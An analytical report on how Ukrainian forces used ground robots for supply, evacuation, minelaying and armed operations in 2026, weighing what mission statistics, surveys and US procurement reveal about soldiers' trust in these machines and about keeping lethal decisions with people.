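Ukrainian forces completed 203,019 supply and evacuation missions with ground robots in the first 11 months of 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Наземні роботизовані комплекси цього року вже виконали понад 200 тисяч завдань* (2026). The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November, according to h.ua's *Наземні роботи виконали понад 200 тисяч фронтових місій* (2026).

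Robots were used mainly for supply. Bidochko reports that about 95% of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, were supply or evacuation, while 2% were combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025, and by January 2026 they were moving ten times as much, 300 tons a month. According to the brigade, robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and the dead.

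Robots also lay mines. National Guard units have used robots to place 143,000 mines and other obstacles, deliver nearly 6,200 tonnes of cargo and evacuate 499 soldiers, according to h.ua. In the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* (2026), Vladyslav Urubkov of Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian foundation that supports the armed forces, describes minelaying as a growing use.

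Part of the growth in robot use came from new users, because the number of units with ground robots nearly doubled between January and May 2026, from 117 to 230. The overall growth therefore does not necessarily mean that soldiers relied on robots more as they got to know them. The tenfold rise within the 3rd Assault Brigade is better evidence of that because it comes from a single unit, but the brigade may have used robots more only because it received more of them or because the roads became too dangerous for anything else.

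Units also have an incentive to use robots. Bidochko explains that an official system checks completed missions and awards points, which units can exchange for equipment. A commander might therefore send a robot on a trip that a pickup truck could have made safely. The checks make it harder to fake missions, but they don't show why a unit chose a robot.

The system counts only completed missions, so the totals can't show how reliable the robots are. November's 31,769 completed missions could have come with 3,000 failures or 30,000. One manufacturer's chief executive told an interviewer in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day. That could mean the robots were unreliable or just that the brigade used them constantly, depending on how many trips they made.

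Estimates of how much ground robots carry are also hard to compare. Small Wars Journal reports that they handle about 80% of front-line logistics, and Bidochko writes that they make up to 90% of one regiment's deliveries. Yet Bidochko also writes that heavy aerial drones bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions. The figures may cover different stretches of the journey, or different units.

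### Learning the limits

Bidochko reports that robots that do well on test ranges often first encounter their hardest terrain in combat, and that a vehicle suited to a town may fail in dense woodland. Units modify the machines locally as they discover such problems. The West Point cadets with the dog-like robot also discovered its limits in the woods, but they could leave it behind and continue the exercise.

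Urubkov says units record how many missions each vehicle completes, how often it comes back, how much it delivers and how long repairs take. They use these figures in reviews after missions. This should help commanders calibrate their trust, provided they separate the results by route and task.

Small Wars Journal notes that driving a ground robot is harder to learn than it looks, because the operator needs a thorough understanding of the terrain and different navigational judgement from a drone pilot's. Robots also run out of battery and ammunition, and Urubkov adds that units need people to scout routes, plan missions, maintain communications and repair vehicles. Much of a commander's trust that a robot will arrive is therefore trust in these people.

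They all depend on the control link, which Urubkov calls the biggest constraint on UGVs. Many early ground robots had a control range of 2 to 5 km, but supply and evacuation routes now run 15 to 20 km through the kill zone. The vehicles' top speed is around 15 km/h, so one mission can require hours of uninterrupted control. If the video cuts out, the vehicle may get stuck in a crater or on an exposed road.

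Jamming makes such failures more likely. *Combat UGVs in Recent Operations* (Böhm, Nohel and Zahradníček, 2026) cites trials in which jamming could completely block the connection between a UGV and its control station. Since mid-2026, Russia has used a new system to jam the frequencies that Ukraine's Starlink satellite terminals depend on. Ukrainian units switch between radio, Starlink, fibre-optic cable and aerial relays depending on distance, terrain and jamming.

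A robot can lose its communications link and still complete its mission. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders sent a robot called Bizon to fetch a casualty because they judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The round trip, about 12 km each way, took 12 hours. On the way, a drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the wounded soldier survived.

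In the Bristol gas-leak experiment, a three-minute silence lowered people's trust. Ukrainian crews may react less strongly because they expect interruptions and prepare backup links, but nobody appears to have measured this. Their practice does show that people can rely heavily on a machine they expect to fail, as long as they plan for the failure. A vehicle that could carry on or turn back by itself after losing contact would make this easier, and Bidochko lists that ability among developers' current priorities.

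### Armed robots

The best-known armed robot of the war, a Droid TW 12.7 with a heavy machine gun, held a road junction against repeated Russian attacks for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps called this the country's "first fully robotic defensive operation of a position", according to Small Wars Journal.

"Fully robotic" here means that no infantry stood at the junction. Drones detected enemy movement and passed the information to a remote operator, who controlled the gun. The corps relied on the robot to stay in working order, on the drones to keep watch, and on the operator, not the robot, to decide who was an enemy. It is also unclear from the public accounts how hard that decision was. If only Russian soldiers ever approached the junction, the operator had a much easier decision than a squad leader in an inhabited village.

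Robots have taken part in attacks too. The Khartiia Brigade carried out Ukraine's first fully robotic operation with ground drones in late 2024. In October 2025, Defense One quoted the military analyst Jack Watling as saying that Ukrainian forces like to mount weapons on UGVs for assaults because a weapon that gives sustained fire from outside a prepared position is easy for the enemy to hit, so it is better to have no gunner beside it. Here again, the commander may use the robot to protect the gunner, even if a gunner would shoot better.

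In November 2026, Russian sources reported a much larger attack near Lyman, with 28 armed Ukrainian robots. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges among their equipment. The Russians, who were under attack, may have miscounted or had reasons to exaggerate. Bidochko says each drone still generally needs its own operator. If the count is right and the same was true of these robots, at least 28 people controlled them.

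One operation came closer to relying on a machine's judgement. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat carried a ground robot across the Black Sea to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it rolled ashore and fired on targets. Ukraine had sent commandos to raid the same place two years earlier. The robot had a remotely operated machine gun with AI-assisted targeting. Bidochko does not specify whether the software found targets, tracked targets that an operator had chosen or just helped with aiming. Only finding targets would require the software to judge who or what was a threat.

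### Which decisions people keep

Ukrainian units used ground robots for carrying before they used them much for fighting, and people still make the decision to kill. Urubkov says that people stay in control, especially of lethal decisions. A Ukrainian official quoted by Small Wars Journal said that children and elderly people still live in the areas where the army operates, so letting robots decide whom to kill "would be a very dangerous development".

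The official's reason is that fighters are hard to tell from civilians, which also worried the Estonian interviewees and many of the officers and cadets in surveys. But the robots' technical limits would lead to the same practice even without this concern. Bidochko writes that most so-called autonomous systems follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles while operators make the important decisions. The chief executive of Ark Robotics estimates that no more than 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. Keeping decisions from machines that can't make them isn't evidence of restraint, so Ukraine's practice will be more informative once better software is available.

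Soldiers rely on a teleoperated carrier to reach its destination. Relying on a machine that assesses situations without an operator would mean acting on its assessment of, for example, whether a person in a doorway is a fighter.

Ground robots in Ukraine have made two hundred thousand deliveries and evacuations, which is good evidence that soldiers will depend on a remote-controlled vehicle when the danger is obvious. But these missions provide almost no evidence about whether soldiers would believe a vehicle's software when the threat is unclear, because the robots rarely have to identify anyone.

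### The wounded and the infantry

The people who depend most on a robot usually don't choose to use it. A commander approves the trip and an operator steers from a safer place, but a wounded soldier has to lie on the machine while it crosses the kill zone. This soldier has the vulnerability that Lee and See's definition of trust requires, and is often too badly hurt to take over or get off.

Nobody seems to have published a survey of soldiers evacuated by robots or of infantry supplied by them. Evacuation figures can't replace such a survey. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, robots carry out every evacuation, so wounded soldiers ride them whether they trust them or are terrified of them. We could learn more from soldiers' choices in a unit that still has stretcher teams, especially if some preferred to wait for one.

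Infantry who receive food and ammunition by robot may have little choice about it, but their behaviour could still show whether they trust the robot to arrive. A squad that expects the next delivery can fire freely and drink its water, while a squad with doubts will ration both. Delivery totals would be the same in either case, so they could not be used to measure trust.

Commanders and officials differ on whether robots will replace infantry. Andrii Biletsky, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, said in March 2026 that UGVs could eventually replace up to a third of the soldiers along the front, according to Milwaukee Independent. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* describes a Ukrainian concept whose goal is not to replace soldiers. Urubkov thinks that robots change which jobs an army needs people for but don't reduce the number of people it needs. These statements don't show whether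 the soldiers in the trenches want the robots.

Some people in this war may not share the attachment that Carpenter looked for among bomb-disposal specialists. One speaker in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* calls a robot "a hunk of iron sent to do the job" and adds that nobody needs to feel for the robots. This attitude makes it easier to send a seventh robot after losing six. But this is one person's remark, and a soldier rescued by the seventh robot might feel differently.

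### What practitioners would introduce first

Böhm and colleagues, at the Czech University of Defence, reviewed the use of ground robots in Syria, Gaza and Ukraine and then consulted ten military practitioners. The practitioners rated their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.58. They agreed most strongly, at 4.9, that robots near the front should be cheap, repairable and expendable, and that armies should develop them together with aerial drones, reconnaissance and digital command systems.

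The practitioners were scoring statements that summarised the researchers' existing conclusions, not rating their own trust, and every average was at least 4.3, so the scores don't separate their views very well. In a more revealing question, each practitioner chose up to three roles with the most potential to be introduced in the near future.

| Role | Practitioners who chose it (of ten) |
|---|---|
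| Supply | 9 |
| Evacuating casualties | 5 |
| Bomb disposal and engineering | 5 |
| Direct fire support | 2 |
| Expendable robot that waits for a target and explodes | 1 |
| Autonomous attack or replacing infantry | 0 |

The order resembles the pattern in Ukraine, with supply far ahead of combat. But the practitioners seem to have considered more than how well robots work in each role. Böhm and colleagues rate the technology as more mature for bomb disposal and mine clearing than for supply, yet supply got nearly twice as many votes. The practitioners may have been thinking of where an army most needs help, and the need for a robot is a poor measure of trust in it.

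The last row combines two ideas, so it is also unclear what they rejected. A practitioner could believe that software will soon be able to attack a marked bunker but that no robot can hold ground as infantry does. The consultation was anonymous, and the paper does not report whether any of the ten had used a UGV. Böhm and colleagues intended the consultation as a check on their review and warn against generalising from it.

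### American purchases in 2026

In June 2025, the US Army's training command assessed Khartiia's robotic assault and recommended pairing ground robots with aerial drones and giving engineers robots that can clear obstacles. In April 2026, SAG-U and NSATU, the American and NATO staffs that help Ukraine, circulated the white paper *Unmanned Ground Systems at the Tactical Edge* through their *Weekly Ukraine Insights Bulletin* (2026).

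U.S. purchases are still small by Ukrainian standards. The Pentagon committed more than $115 million to UGV projects in the 2026 fiscal year, while Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 vehicles in the first seven months of 2026. UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* takes both figures from Croxton's November report.

The Marine Corps and the army's 75th Ranger Regiment are spending nearly $25 million on more than a dozen Overland AI vehicles for supply and defence against drones. The Marines' part is the June production contract, which *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production* (Williams, 2026) links to ground-based air defence. Overland also won more than $34 million in August and September for vehicles that breach obstacles autonomously.

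The contracts pay nearly $25 million for more than a dozen vehicles, or up to about $2 million each, although that may include training and support. The armed Ukrainian robot costs about a hundredth as much. A commander who would readily lose six cheap robots to rescue one soldier might also lose six expensive ones, but would probably hesitate to risk even one to deliver water. American soldiers may therefore need to trust their vehicles more than Ukrainians do before they use them as freely.

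They will also have to trust them with more, because American programmes put greater emphasis on autonomy. This is partly because the military expects to fight without reliable communications. Soldiers train to complete their mission when cut off, and Byron Boots, Overland's chief executive, argues that autonomous systems should meet the same standard. A vehicle that keeps going without a link would solve the biggest problem Ukrainian operators have, but nobody could correct it if it chose the wrong track.

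Spending on ground robots may not lead to their use. Bidochko notes that two earlier American programmes, Future Combat Systems and the Robotic Combat Vehicle, stalled because of cost or doubts about whether the vehicles would survive. The army has since set up an organisation called Mission Autonomy, which starts from a battlefield problem and works out the requirements with industry. At its launch in Detroit, one attendee with years of experience in army robotics asked whether this was just another reset.
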